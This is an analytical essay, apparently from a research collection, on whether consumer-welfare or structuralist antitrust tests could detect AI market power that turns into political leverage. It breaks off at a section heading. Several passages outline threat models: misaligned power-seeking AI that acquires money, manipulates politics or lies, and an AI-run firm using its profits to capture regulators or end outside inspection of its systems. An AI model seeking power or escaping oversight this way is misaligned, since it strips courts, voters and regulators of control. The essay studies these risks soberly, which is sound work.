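# Consumer welfare and structuralist antitrust as tests for dangerous AI market power

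## What antitrust law tests for, and the AI danger in question

Antitrust, which most countries call competition law, is the law against cartels, monopolization and mergers that harm competition. In the United States it rests mainly on three statutes: the Sherman Act of 1890, and the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. Two schools disagree about when private economic power is harmful enough for these laws to apply. Supporters of the consumer welfare standard ask whether a practice leaves a firm's trading partners, usually its customers, worse off. Structuralists treat the number and size of firms as grounds for intervention without proof of harm to buyers in each case, partly because they expect economic power to turn into political power. This old concern now extends to AI systems, or the people who own or direct them, which might gather wealth through ordinary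 business and later use it to escape political control. The two schools would look for warning signs of this in different places.

### Cartels, monopolies and mergers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act condemns "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Even two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense, and the Supreme Court long ago read the ban to cover only unreasonable restraints. As the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its overview of the statutes, courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids as illegal regardless of the justification. An individual who makes such an agreement risks up to ten years in prison. Courts judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, weighing a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

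Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a firm to monopolize or try to monopolize. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The words "may be" allow a court to act on a forecast, before anyone has paid a higher price. Section 7 does not apply to a firm that grows by winning customers without buying its rivals.

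All three prohibitions rest on the idea of market power, which is a seller's ability to keep its price above the competitive level without losing so many sales that the higher price becomes unprofitable. Small amounts of market power are common. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*, a report the department withdrew in 2009, gives the example of a dry cleaner whose neighbors will pay slightly more to avoid walking another block or two. Monopoly power is much greater and more durable market power, and courts usually infer it from a firm's market share. Herbert Hovenkamp's *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power* (2025) traces the thresholds. In 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought a 33 percent share was clearly too little, 64 percent doubtful and 90 percent enough. In 2025, in a case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg observed that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power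 in a firm with a share below 75 percent.

Market share is only a proxy for market power, though. A dominant firm raises the market price by selling less. If its rivals can expand immediately and at little cost, they replace the lost output and the price does not rise, so even a firm that starts with 90 percent of the market only loses share. If rivals cannot expand at all, a firm with a fairly low share can raise the price. Hovenkamp warns that rivals in purely digital services can often expand almost as easily as in the first case, because serving one more user costs them almost nothing.

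In the United States, having a monopoly is not illegal by itself, and neither is charging high prices, as the FTC tells businesses. The best-known explanation comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York State, had a statutory duty to share its network with competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T sued, alleging that Verizon filled competitors' orders late or not at all to discourage customers from using those competitors. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that monopolization requires more than monopoly power. The firm must have acquired or kept that power willfully, as opposed to growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". He argued that the hope of charging monopoly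 prices, at least for a while, draws people into the risky ventures that produce innovation, and that punishing success would remove that hope. He also worried that courts would mistake hard competition for exclusion and so deter the conduct the law exists to protect.

An American court in a monopolization case therefore looks for both monopoly power and bad conduct. If a company becomes dominant because its product is the best, the court has nothing to correct, no matter how rich the company gets or what it might do with the money.

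### Suspicion of size, consumer welfare, and suspicion again

Antitrust law was never concerned only with prices. Even Marar (2024), whose primer *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law* is hostile to structuralism, writes that Congress passed the Sherman Act amid fears that trusts such as Standard Oil could threaten American democracy. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), officials under Franklin Roosevelt saw antitrust as a way to keep private actors from quasi-sovereign control over essential infrastructure. The Supreme Court later found that fear of "a rising tide of economic concentration" was the dominant theme of the debates when Congress tightened the merger rule in 1950.

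The Court repeated those words in *United States v. Von's Grocery Co.* (1966), where it ruled against a merger between two grocery chains in Los Angeles. It relied heavily on market structure, reasoning that two powerful companies had merged in a market with a marked trend toward concentration. It held that judges must assess a merger's immediate impact and predict its effect on future competition. Earlier in the decade, the Court had also adopted a presumption that a merger was illegal if it gave one firm more than 30 percent of a market, unless the firm could prove otherwise.

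Economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago, with allies at Harvard, attacked this way of thinking. They argued that firms often grow large because their products are cheaper or better, and that punishing size on speculation deters conduct that buyers would have welcomed. Their argument prevailed. In 1979, in a case about hearing aids, the Supreme Court called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription", and *Wither Consumer Welfare?* (Ginsburg, 2025) says consumer welfare has guided antitrust policy for more than four decades since. *Antitrust Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes continuing disagreement about what the term means. The European tradition instead seeks to preserve decentralized markets and "fair" competition, according to *Antitrust Undone* (ITIF, 2026), which is critical of that tradition.

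Around 2017, a group of American lawyers and scholars, including Lina Khan and Tim Wu, set out to reverse the Chicago victory. They called themselves neo-Brandeisians after Justice Louis Brandeis, who opposed bigness in business in the early twentieth century. President Biden made Khan chair of the FTC and put Jonathan Kanter in charge of antitrust at the Justice Department. In a speech at the University of Chicago, Kanter counted 831 academic articles that invoke the "consumer welfare standard" and pointed out that the phrase appears in no statute. This is true, but the hearing-aid case comes close to the phrase, which weakens his point. Kanter made a larger historical claim to the New York City Bar Association, arguing that the makers of the Sherman and Clayton Acts cared about economic liberty because they linked it to the freedom of the nation.

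The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby with an interest in the outcome, judges that the challenge failed, since Congress left the statutes alone and courts rejected most of the new merger theories. But dissatisfaction with the old consensus outlasted the Biden administration. An article from the Cato Institute (2025) describes a "new right" antitrust among President Trump's second-term enforcers and argues that it will serve consumers less well than the traditional conservative kind. One of those enforcers, FTC commissioner Mark Meador (2025), has urged conservatives to reinvigorate their understanding of competition and consumer welfare. Courts still apply the consumer welfare standard, but people in both parties now dispute how far it should go.

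### Lawful wealth, political leverage, and the loss of checks

The danger is that an AI system, or the people who own or direct it, could earn or come to control resources through ordinary lawful business and later use them to buy or compel political decisions. Those decisions could then remove outside checks, leaving courts, voters, regulators and rivals unable to correct whoever holds the power. Much of the money would be economic rent, which is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business and is therefore free for other uses. Political leverage, the ability to change what a government does, can come from money, information or the government's dependence on a supplier.

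Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs divide the wider problem in much the same way in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favors even when others resist. They count a case as extreme only if AI helps a few actors acquire power, those actors use it to disempower most people, and the result becomes too entrenched for anyone to contest or reverse. Entrenchment separates this danger from everyday lobbying, since a company that wins a tax break can lose it after the next election.

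Many of the dangers people fear from AI fall outside these three steps. No one would expect a competition authority to prevent a coup carried out with hacked military robots, for example. Antitrust has a possible role only where the power grows in markets, and in those cases the first step may not look wrong to anyone.

The most familiar candidate for such power is the company that develops the AI. If AI systems took over AI research, one developer might pull far ahead of its competitors and sell to the whole economy, including the state. Stead and Hobbs point out that whoever controls the AI services that governments and industries depend on could dictate terms and resist regulation. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem from a career-advice nonprofit, adds that elected governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented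 workers pay more tax. If AI companies came to supply most of the revenue, that reason would weaken, and the companies could influence governments without bribing them.

A small group that directs AI systems could hold the power too, whether or not it owns a developer. Large projects have always needed many people, who can refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours puts the workforce that runs Amazon at 1.5 million. A group with enough AI labor would have to persuade fewer people that its plans were tolerable. The same holds inside an organization, where a chief executive still depends on a board and on senior managers who might rebel. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) describes a financial version, in which investors find that they get the best returns by pooling capital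 and delegating decisions to a few agents, human or AI. This scenario is conjecture, but it matters here because such a pool could own stakes in hundreds of markets without dominating any of them.

The remaining candidate is an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Much later discussion of this possibility relies on Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses "power" for whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, such as money, computing capacity, infrastructure and social influence. He confines his argument to AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. They make and execute plans based on a model of the world. And that model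 is good enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith calls an AI system's behavior misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A system that tries to make money on the stock market and misjudges a price is incompetent, like an employee who gives a bad presentation. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company. Misaligned behavior counts as power-seeking when the system is actively trying to gain or keep power.

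Power is useful for almost any objective, so an AI system that plans well toward a faulty one will generally have an incentive to acquire it. Carlsmith calls this instrumental convergence and offers it as an empirical prediction with possible exceptions. For example, an AI system running an electrical grid might wrongly favor one town over another but never consider a plan for gaining power, and the harm it did would be limited. A common objection is that many intelligent humans don't seek much power. Carlsmith replies that this is largely due to their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would take a billion dollars if it required little effort. The reply has some force, though he concedes that training might produce AI systems that don't seek power even when it would serve them. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe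 from power-seeking AI before 2070 at about 5 percent, a figure he called highly unstable, and a year later he put it at more than 10 percent.

Commerce is a small part of what concerns Carlsmith. His examples of power-seeking include hacking, lying, gaining access to financial resources, increasing human reliance on AI systems and manipulating politics. The commercial route differs from the others because an AI system that a company deploys to make money does what its designers intended when it makes money. The misalignment lies in what the money is for, which can't be determined from prices or market shares.

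### When a test tracks the danger

A legal test determines when a court or agency may intervene. It tracks the danger if it makes intervention more likely where the three steps are under way and less likely where they are not. It must do both, because a law against all companies would also catch the harmless ones, and a law that never applied would miss the dangerous ones.

An invented example shows how hard it is to catch dangerous firms while sparing harmless ones. Of 1,000 large firms, 10 are dangerous, and a test catches nine of them but also condemns a fifth of the 990 harmless firms. That is 198 harmless firms, so only about 4 percent of the 207 firms condemned are dangerous. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the Verizon case the justices worried most about wrongful condemnation. This is reasonable for an ordinary overcharge, since a court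 that misses it this year can still award damages later, but once political control is entrenched, there is no later chance to remedy it. Condemning the 198 harmless firms also does real harm to everyone who buys from them.

Neither school designed its test to detect dangerous AI market power. Erik Hovenkamp, who defends the mainstream approach in *Economics or Populism?* (2026), calls the consumer welfare principle narrow by design and would leave the political influence of the rich to campaign finance law and similar rules. The structuralists did consider political power, but they had in mind oil trusts and grocery chains, whose owners the public could tax, prosecute or outlive. If either test does badly against the AI danger, it may still be a sound rule for ordinary cases such as supermarket mergers.

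Each test can be judged by whether it catches the dangerous cases, including those in which prices fall and customers are content, whether it spares the harmless ones, whether it responds in time, and whether acting on it reduces the danger.

Slowness is a general weakness of antitrust. One commenter in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, gave "Antitrust moves slowly" as a reason to expect the risk of concentrated power to persist over five years. The deadline is also stricter than in an ordinary case, because enforcement has to come before the company gains leverage. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which a president proposes to block a merger that would put 60 percent of the computing power for American AI under one company. Economic models that run on that company's own technology predict collapse,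 and the proposal is quietly dropped. The government in the story has the legal power it needs, but it can no longer get advice from anyone except the company it wants to restrain.

The classic structural remedy is to break up the firm. Hovenkamp objects that small firms can pool their political influence through trade associations, so a breakup may not change the lobbying much. A breakup could be even less effective against an AI system with its own aims, because splitting a company whose business runs on such a system may leave two companies, each with a copy.

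## The consumer welfare standard

Erik Hovenkamp recommends the consumer welfare standard because it tests for harm to buyers instead of harm to rivals. A court cannot protect competition simply by protecting competitors, as two of his examples show. When Costco opens a store in a new town, local grocers lose sales even though competition is working as it should. Price-fixing harms competition, but rivals outside the cartel gain from it because they can compete more easily against high prices.

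### Whose welfare?

Economists usually measure consumer welfare as consumer surplus. For a single buyer the formula is

consumer surplus = valuation − price

where the valuation is the most that the buyer would willingly pay. Someone who values a glass of wine at 15 dollars and buys it for 10 gets a surplus of 5. People who value the wine at less than its price do not buy it, and their surplus is zero. The sum over all buyers is the consumer surplus of the market.

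Suppose demand for a product follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units buyers purchase. Each unit costs $20 to make. Competition pushes the price down to $20, and buyers purchase 80 units. Consumer surplus is the area of the triangle between the demand curve and the price, which is ½ × 80 × 80, or $3,200. A monopolist with the same cost would maximize its profit by charging $60 and selling 40 units. Consumer surplus would then be ½ × 40 × 40, or $800, and the monopolist's profit would be 40 × 40, or $1,600. Buyers would lose $2,400, of which $1,600 would go to the monopolist. The remaining $800 is deadweight loss, which no one receives. It arises because the monopolist doesn't sell 40 units that buyers value at more than they cost to make.

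Versions of the standard differ on whether the 1,600 transferred from buyers to the monopolist matters. The legal scholar Robert Bork, later a federal judge, made the phrase "consumer welfare" famous in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), but he used it for the combined surplus of consumers and producers. Herbert Hovenkamp's *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* (2019) quotes Bork calling it "merely another term for the wealth of the nation". On this view the transfer is neither good nor bad, and only the 800 counts as harm. Most economists would call Bork's measure total welfare or total surplus. Hovenkamp and most of today's supporters of the standard count only the effects on buyers and others who trade with the firm.

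The two versions can give opposite results for the same merger. Suppose all the firms in the competitive market merge, cutting their unit cost from 20 to 5, and nobody else can enter. The merged firm's most profitable price is 52.50, at which it sells 47.5 units. Consumer surplus falls from 3,200 to about 1,128. Profit rises from zero to about 2,256, so total surplus rises from 3,200 to about 3,384. The merger is therefore acceptable under Bork's version but not under the consumer surplus version, because the price more than doubles.

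The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1968 that a merger's cost savings would often outweigh the harm from higher prices. On a typical assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price, he calculated that a 4 percent cut in cost could make up for a 20 percent rise in price. Herbert Hovenkamp shows that this result depends heavily on Williamson's assumption of perfect competition before the merger, which means the lost sales are to buyers who were barely willing to pay the original price. Most mergers that enforcers challenge take place in markets where prices are already well above cost. There, each lost sale destroys more value, and the merged firm spreads its savings over fewer units. If two firms with 20 percent of the market each merge and competition weakens, the sellers with the other 60 percent may also raise their prices, even though they have saved nothing.

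The total welfare version is also hard for a judge to apply. The judge would need to know the size of the savings, the output over which they accrue and the shape of the demand curve, and then subtract one estimate from another. Herbert Hovenkamp knows of no American court that has based a judgment on this calculation. Bork himself thought that nobody could measure a firm's efficiencies in a particular case, and wanted courts to presume them instead. Under the consumer surplus version, a judge only has to decide whether the price is likely to go up or down, however large the savings.

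American courts adopted Bork's phrase "consumer welfare" without settling what it meant. *The Antitrust Consumer Welfare Paradox* (Orbach, 2010) criticizes Bork for misusing basic economic terms and the courts for adopting them without analysis. As late as 2005, Charles Rule, a former antitrust chief in the Reagan administration, told a federal commission that consumer welfare and total welfare were "just two different labels for the same concept." In practice, judges have sided with buyers. *The Fundamental Goal of Antitrust* (Kirkwood and Lande, 2008) reports that no court in recent years had chosen efficiency when it conflicted with protecting consumers. Such conflicts seem to be rare, since Herbert Hovenkamp finds it hard to name an American case whose outcome depended on the choice. He thinks Bork did more to shape the law by accepting efficiency claims without proof and doubting nearly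 every claim of harm.

### Price, output and what they miss

Courts generally look at price and output instead of trying to measure surplus, which is harder to observe but usually moves with them. According to Erik Hovenkamp, a judge can generally infer harm from a higher price if output is likely to fall and the restraint does not improve the product. Either condition may not hold. Uber sets fares for its drivers, who might otherwise undercut one another. This raises the price of a ride, but if fares fell much further, many drivers would quit and fewer rides would be available. The American Bar Association's accreditation rules limit the supply of legal education, but a federal appeals court declined to condemn them automatically because they might also raise its quality.

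Conduct can harm consumers without changing price or output for a while. If competing firms agreed to cut their research budgets, customers might notice nothing for years, but they would lose the better products that competition would have produced. A court can treat the agreement as anticompetitive under the consumer welfare standard, because buyers value better products more and cheaper production methods lower prices. In principle, the standard therefore covers more than short-run prices, contrary to a common complaint. The complaint is closer to the truth about practice, because an effect on next year's price is much easier to prove than the loss of an invention that was never made.

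The word "consumer" is also misleading, because supporters of the standard count harm to suppliers and workers as well. A stapler manufacturer with enough power as a buyer, which economists call monopsony, can push down what it pays for steel and labor by buying less. This hurts steelmakers and workers much as a monopoly hurts customers. Some supporters would prefer the term "trading partner welfare". Herbert Hovenkamp (2020), in *Antitrust: What Counts as Consumer Welfare?*, proposes that enforcers focus on output instead of price, arguing that higher output benefits workers and most small firms as well as buyers.

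A fall in payments to suppliers, however, can result from either monopsony or greater efficiency. When two carmakers merge, one dealer can sell both brands, so the merged company may need fewer dealers. Herbert Hovenkamp regards this as a saving and would look at output to distinguish it from monopsony. A firm exploiting its suppliers buys and sells less, whereas a firm that has become more efficient sells more. Some cases remain hard, particularly those about wages, because people near subsistence may work longer hours when their pay falls. Under the output test, a company that replaced its staff with AI systems would look efficient, since it would sell more while hiring fewer people. The lost wages would not count as competitive harm unless the company had also restrained competition for workers.

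Erik Hovenkamp argues that the consumer welfare standard is a diagnostic tool, though critics often describe it as an instruction to maximize consumer welfare. Judges consult it only when they have found a restraint and are unsure whether to condemn it. If a firm decides on its own to raise its price, consumer surplus falls, but there is no restraint to diagnose. The standard's supporters also did not mean it to cover every benefit that antitrust could bring, such as a billionaire meddling less in politics after a court breaks up their companies.

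### A monopolist with lower prices

Now a new firm enters the competitive market, where the price is 20. AI systems run the firm and do the work that its rivals pay people to do, so its cost is 5 per unit. It charges 19, sells 81 units, and takes the whole market. Its rivals can still make the product for 20 and would return if the price rose above that. The firm's profit is 14 × 81, or 1,134, and consumer surplus is ½ × 81 × 81, or 3,280.5.

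| Market | Cost | Price | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 20 | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Ordinary monopoly | 20 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Merger to monopoly with savings | 5 | 52.50 | 47.5 | 1,128 | 2,256 | 3,384 |
| AI-run entrant | 5 | 19 | 81 | 3,280.5 | 1,134 | 4,414.5 |

Buyers are slightly better off than under competition. They receive about 7 percent of the gain, and the firm keeps the rest. The standard ignores this split because it considers only whether buyers are worse off. Bork's version, based on total welfare, also counts the firm's gain and so favors the outcome more strongly. The long dispute between total welfare and consumer surplus therefore makes no difference here, and neither measure addresses concerns about what the firm will do with its money.

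How much of the 1,134 profit is economic rent depends on what the cost of 5 includes. If it already covers a normal return to investors and the expense of developing the AI systems, the firm could spend the entire profit on politics and stay in business. A real company would have to use some of the profit to pay for past research, but the gap between a cost of 5 and a price of 19 would still leave a good deal to spend on politics.

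The firm makes every sale in the market, so it is a monopolist by share. But a court might hesitate to find monopoly power, since the firm cannot charge more than 20 without bringing its rivals back. If the rivals had sold their factories and could not return, the firm could charge 52.50, the same price as the merged firm, and buyers would be far worse off than before it entered. The increase would still be lawful, because the firm won its position with a cheaper product.

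### Why low prices are usually lawful

The rivals might sue the AI-run firm for predatory pricing, cutting prices to drive out or discipline competitors and later profiting from higher prices. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, a small cigarette maker near collapse, had rescued itself by selling generic cigarettes at a list price about 30 percent below that of the famous brands. Brown & Williamson, which was losing customers to these generics, introduced its own and beat Liggett's price by giving wholesalers larger rebates. Liggett claimed that its rival was selling at a loss to force generic prices up and protect its own profits on branded cigarettes. A jury awarded Liggett almost 50 million dollars. The trial court tripled the award, then set it aside. Bork argued the case for Brown & Williamson before the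 Supreme Court, which ruled in the company's favor.

Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion requires proof that the price is below an appropriate measure of the seller's own costs and that the seller has a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses later. A monopolization claim under the Sherman Act requires a stronger prospect, a "dangerous probability". The two sides in this case agreed to use average variable cost, which is roughly the cost per unit of inputs that vary with output, such as tobacco and paper. The Court left open whether that is always the right measure.

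Each requirement has its own justification. A price above cost may hurt rivals badly, but usually because the seller is more efficient, and judges who tried to catch the exceptions would deter legitimate price cuts. Pricing below cost can injure competition only if the seller later raises prices enough to recover its losses with interest. Otherwise buyers pay less and the seller bears the loss, so Kennedy called unsuccessful predation "in general a boon to consumers".

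Liggett's case failed on recoupment. The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months, but the company had only 11 or 12 percent of the cigarette market. If prices rose, most of the extra profit would go to its competitors. For Brown & Williamson to break even, the industry would have to collect about 9 dollars for every dollar the company had lost. Sales of generic cigarettes had also grown from 2.8 billion in 1981 to 80 billion in 1989, so there was little sign that anyone had suppressed them.

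A suit against the AI-run firm would fail sooner, since its price of 19 is nearly four times its cost. If it charged 4 instead, it would sell 96 units and lose 96 dollars, and consumer surplus would rise to 4,608. A judge would then ask whether the firm could later recover its losses through higher prices. But its owners might expect repayment in another form, such as a government contract in another market or a promise that no one will investigate them. The Court described recoupment as a return "in the form of later monopoly profits", so a political return would not satisfy the rule. As long as prices in the original market stayed low, the judge would have to treat the episode as a benefit to buyers.

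### A separate argument for caution

Part of the courts' reluctance to intervene comes from concern about judicial error. *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook 1984) starts from the fact that judges know little about the businesses before them, and so will make mistakes in both directions. Successful firms often cannot explain why a practice works, while the competitors it injures can sue at once, long before economists understand it. If judges wrongly permit a harmful practice, monopoly prices attract new firms and the harm shrinks over time, but if they wrongly condemn a useful one, the precedent binds everyone and the benefits may be gone for good. Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at Chicago, concluded that courts should lean toward acquittal, though he admitted that the market's correction "may be a long time coming".

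The consumer welfare standard defines harm, while Easterbrook's argument concerns which mistakes to risk when a court cannot tell whether harm has occurred. Lina Khan and other critics wrongly treat the argument as part of the standard. Erik Hovenkamp defends the standard and has criticized the argument, which is good evidence that the two are separate. Thomas Lambert, in an article submitted to the House Judiciary Committee, likewise accepts that antitrust should minimize the combined cost of errors and of reaching decisions, but doubts that wrongful convictions are systematically worse than wrongful acquittals. A judge could apply the consumer welfare standard and still put the burden of proof on a dominant firm.

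*The Easterbrook Theorem*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, interprets Easterbrook as arguing that even if markets do not correct themselves perfectly, the prospect of sharing in monopoly profits attracts enough competitors to limit the damage. If other companies could build AI systems as good as the AI-run firm's, its margin of 14 on every unit would attract them, the price would fall toward 5, and the firm would have less profit to spend on politics. Competition would then remove the danger as well as the overcharge. But if the firm used its early profits to obtain a law that kept newcomers out, this correction would never happen. Easterbrook himself mentions the economist George Stigler's view that interest groups "purchase" legislation to suppress competition. If Stigler was right, a monopolist can sometimes buy protection from the new competitors that Easterbrook's case for patience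 relies on.

### How well the standard does its own job

Supporters of the standard fairly claim that courts can apply it. Prices and sales leave records, and rough numbers are enough for a judge who needs only the direction of a change. Glick, Lozada and colleagues (2023) raise a deeper objection, that welfare economists have discredited and abandoned the surplus theory on which the standard rests. Willingness to pay is an imperfect guide to well-being. It depends on income, and Orbach quotes a textbook example of addicts who will pay a great deal for heroin without being better off for it. These problems weaken the claim that more consumer surplus always makes society better off, but they matter less in court, where a judge usually has to decide only whether a cartel or merger will make people pay more for the same thing.

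Businesses can also plan around the standard, at least in part. A firm that cuts its price but keeps it above its own cost can be confident that it is safe. Merger outcomes are harder to predict, because the companies forecast savings while the government forecasts higher prices, and both forecasts may be reasonable. Economists of different schools have applied the same standard for decades and reached opposite conclusions about particular practices. Herbert Hovenkamp warns that people can apply any welfare test in a biased way.

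He also acknowledges that American antitrust has failed to keep prices close to costs. One estimate he cites puts the average markup at about 18 percent in 1980 and 67 percent in 2017. Part of the rise could come from technologies with high fixed costs or from weaker unions, so the consumer welfare standard may not be to blame. Still, the figures suggest that a sound definition of harm achieves little if courts demand too much proof of it.

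The requirement to show harm to trading partners also makes antitrust harder to misuse. An official who wants to punish a hostile newspaper owner has to explain to a judge which buyers or suppliers a practice has injured, and the owner can use sales records to dispute the claim. Punishing the owner would be much easier if the official could cite an excess of power in general. The drawback is that the judge must also ignore a real excess of power when no such harm is shown.

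### Captured regulation as consumer harm

The standard could in theory cover some political harm. Suppose the AI-run firm persuades a regulator to adopt a safety rule that only it can meet. With its rivals shut out, the firm raises the price from $19 to $52.50, and consumer surplus falls from $3,280.50 to $1,128. Buyers lose more than $2,000, and the regulator's involvement does not change that loss. The firm would earn about $1,122 more than before, and it already has $1,134 to spend on getting the rule.

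A court with good enough information could compare this risk with the benefit of the lower price. If p is the probability that the firm captures its regulator, expected consumer surplus is (1 − p) × 3,280.5 + p × 1,128, which equals the original 3,200 when p is about 3.7 percent. If capture is more likely than that, buyers would on average have been better off had the firm never entered. The threshold is low because the firm passed on so little of its savings. Had it charged 10, consumer surplus would have been 4,050, and only a capture risk above about 29 percent would have outweighed the benefit. The definition of consumer welfare allows this calculation, and its results could be alarming.

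Courts rarely reach that question, because the firm has only offered a lower price when it enters the market, which gives a judge no restraint to assess, and the government imposes the rule that later excludes its rivals. Lobbying for the rule is generally lawful under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s. Erik Hovenkamp explains that the doctrine protects attempts to influence public officials from antitrust liability whatever their purpose, even when competitors lobby together. The Court has strongly suggested that the First Amendment requires this protection, so Congress might not be able to remove it by amending the Sherman Act.

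The harm would also be hard to prove. In the cigarette case the Court demanded a close analysis of whether one company could raise prices in one market, and the plaintiff lost after a 115-day trial. To stop the AI-run firm at the outset, a plaintiff would have to show that the firm was likely to seek political favors, that officials would grant them, and that the favors would eventually raise prices. Courts accept forecasts more readily in merger cases. But if the firm tried to buy its last capable rival, a judge could block the deal on the ordinary ground that prices would rise. The political forecast would matter only if a merger promised lower prices, and it would then have to outweigh a benefit that is much easier to prove.

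Under the consumer welfare standard, even a court with perfect foresight would count only the political harms that eventually reach buyers or suppliers. The AI-run firm might use its leverage to end outside inspection of its systems, or to shield its owners from prosecution, while still charging 19. Its customers would keep their surplus of 3,280.5, and a judge applying the standard correctly would find no harm to them.

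## The structuralist view that size and concentration are harms

The AI-run firm makes every sale in the market and keeps $1,134 in profit. A structuralist could object to this without finding an injured customer. Some structuralists would take it as a sign that buyers will suffer later. Others would say that the harm has already occurred, because nobody should hold such a position over other people, whatever price they charge. These two claims need different evidence, so a finding that refutes one may not refute the other.

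### The Harvard forecast

In the 1930s the Harvard economist Edward Mason began to classify industries by their structure, chiefly the number and size of the sellers and how hard it was for new ones to enter. His student Joe Bain theorized that structure shapes how firms behave, and that their behavior determines how well the industry performs. If a market has only a few sellers, each knows that the others will notice a price cut and match it, so a cut wins few customers. Prices can then stay high without any conspiracy for a court to punish. In 1951 Bain compared 42 American manufacturing industries and found higher average profits in those where eight firms made more than 70 percent of sales.

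Because structuralists saw market structure as the cause of harm, they wanted to change it. In 1959, Carl Kaysen and Donald Turner, both at Harvard, drafted a law that would have let courts break up firms with lasting market power. Courts would have presumed such power if one company had made half of a market's sales, or four companies 80 percent, for at least five years. But the law made an exception for power that came almost entirely from economies of scale, valid patents or unusual efficiency, which the AI-run firm could probably have used.

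In 1973 Harold Demsetz, an economist in the Chicago tradition, offered another explanation for the high profits Bain had found in concentrated industries. If tacit cooperation were keeping prices up, the small firms in those industries should also earn high profits, since they sell at the same inflated price. Demsetz found that the extra profits went mainly to the largest firms. This suggested that they had grown large because their costs were lower, and that concentration was often a result of success. His finding seriously weakened the Harvard doctrine, because the doctrine is essentially a prediction about prices and profits. Mason's followers and the supporters of consumer welfare mostly agreed on what harm is, but disagreed about how well the number of firms predicts it.

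### Private power as a kind of government

Brandeis objected instead to the power monopolies have over people who depend on them. *The End of Antitrust History Revisited* (Khan, 2020) describes him as a student of what it is like to live under monopolies and be subject to their whims. He wanted what Tim Wu calls "freedom from both public and private coercion". A shopkeeper with only one possible wholesaler has to guess what the wholesaler wants and avoid giving offense, even if the wholesaler is generous and the shopkeeper's accounts show nothing wrong. Demsetz's evidence has no bearing on this complaint, because a wholesaler who became the only option through low costs has as much power over the shopkeeper as one who did so by collusion.

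Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), which takes its title from a 1934 collection of Brandeis's papers, revived this argument for general readers. Wu compares antitrust to the checks and balances of the US Constitution, since both reflect a distrust of concentrated power. He also claims that the German Republic's tolerance of monopolies and cartels helped Hitler gain power, and that fear of the same outcome drove the American antitrust revival after the Second World War. If postwar lawmakers had this fear, it is good evidence of what they wanted the law to do, but it does not prove that monopoly helped cause fascism. Khan, who is sympathetic to the book, finds it odd that Wu relies heavily on the debates behind the Sherman Act yet calls the search for the act's true original meaning an impossible task.

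Zephyr Teachout and Khan tried to make the idea of private government more precise in a 2014 article, *Market Structure and Political Law*. They list powers normally associated with the state (setting policy, regulating markets and taxing) and give examples of large companies exercising each of them. A company that runs a marketplace, for instance, can write rules for its sellers and charge them a fee they cannot avoid. Teachout and Khan add a looser category, dominance, for the remaining political effects of size. In a passage quoted by Erik Hovenkamp, they argue that growing corporate size and concentration undercut self-government "by disproportionately influencing governmental actors". The article thus argues both that a large company may govern people directly, through the terms on which it deals with them, and that it may influence the officials who govern them. The argument about influence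 is an empirical claim about lobbying and its results, while the argument about direct government could be true of a company that never contacted an official.

In *The Twilight of the Technocrats' Monopoly on Antitrust?* (2018), the legal scholar Sandeep Vaheesan objects to antitrust's focus on consumers. Large businesses also have power over people as workers, entrepreneurs and citizens, and he argues that Congress meant to protect them in all these roles. He also rejects the claim that the consumer welfare standard keeps politics out of antitrust. Markets depend on laws of property, contract and incorporation, so the state has already chosen some beneficiaries, and a rule that favors buyers is another such choice. He thinks elected representatives should make these choices, though he does not want officials to use the law to reward friends and punish enemies. This seems right, but a judge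 can still find one political choice much easier to apply than another, and ease of application was the main advantage of the consumer welfare standard.

Present-day neo-Brandeisians accept large firms in some industries. Khan defines "antimonopoly" as a framework for checking private concentrations of economic power, and adds that it does not always require competition or decentralization. The government might leave a railroad or a water company as a monopoly and regulate its prices. Neo-Brandeisians care whether anyone outside the company can hold it to account, which is close to the concern about AI systems that escape outside checks. The Harvard economists would have had no particular reason to care about such accountability if prices were low.

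### How low prices can build dominance

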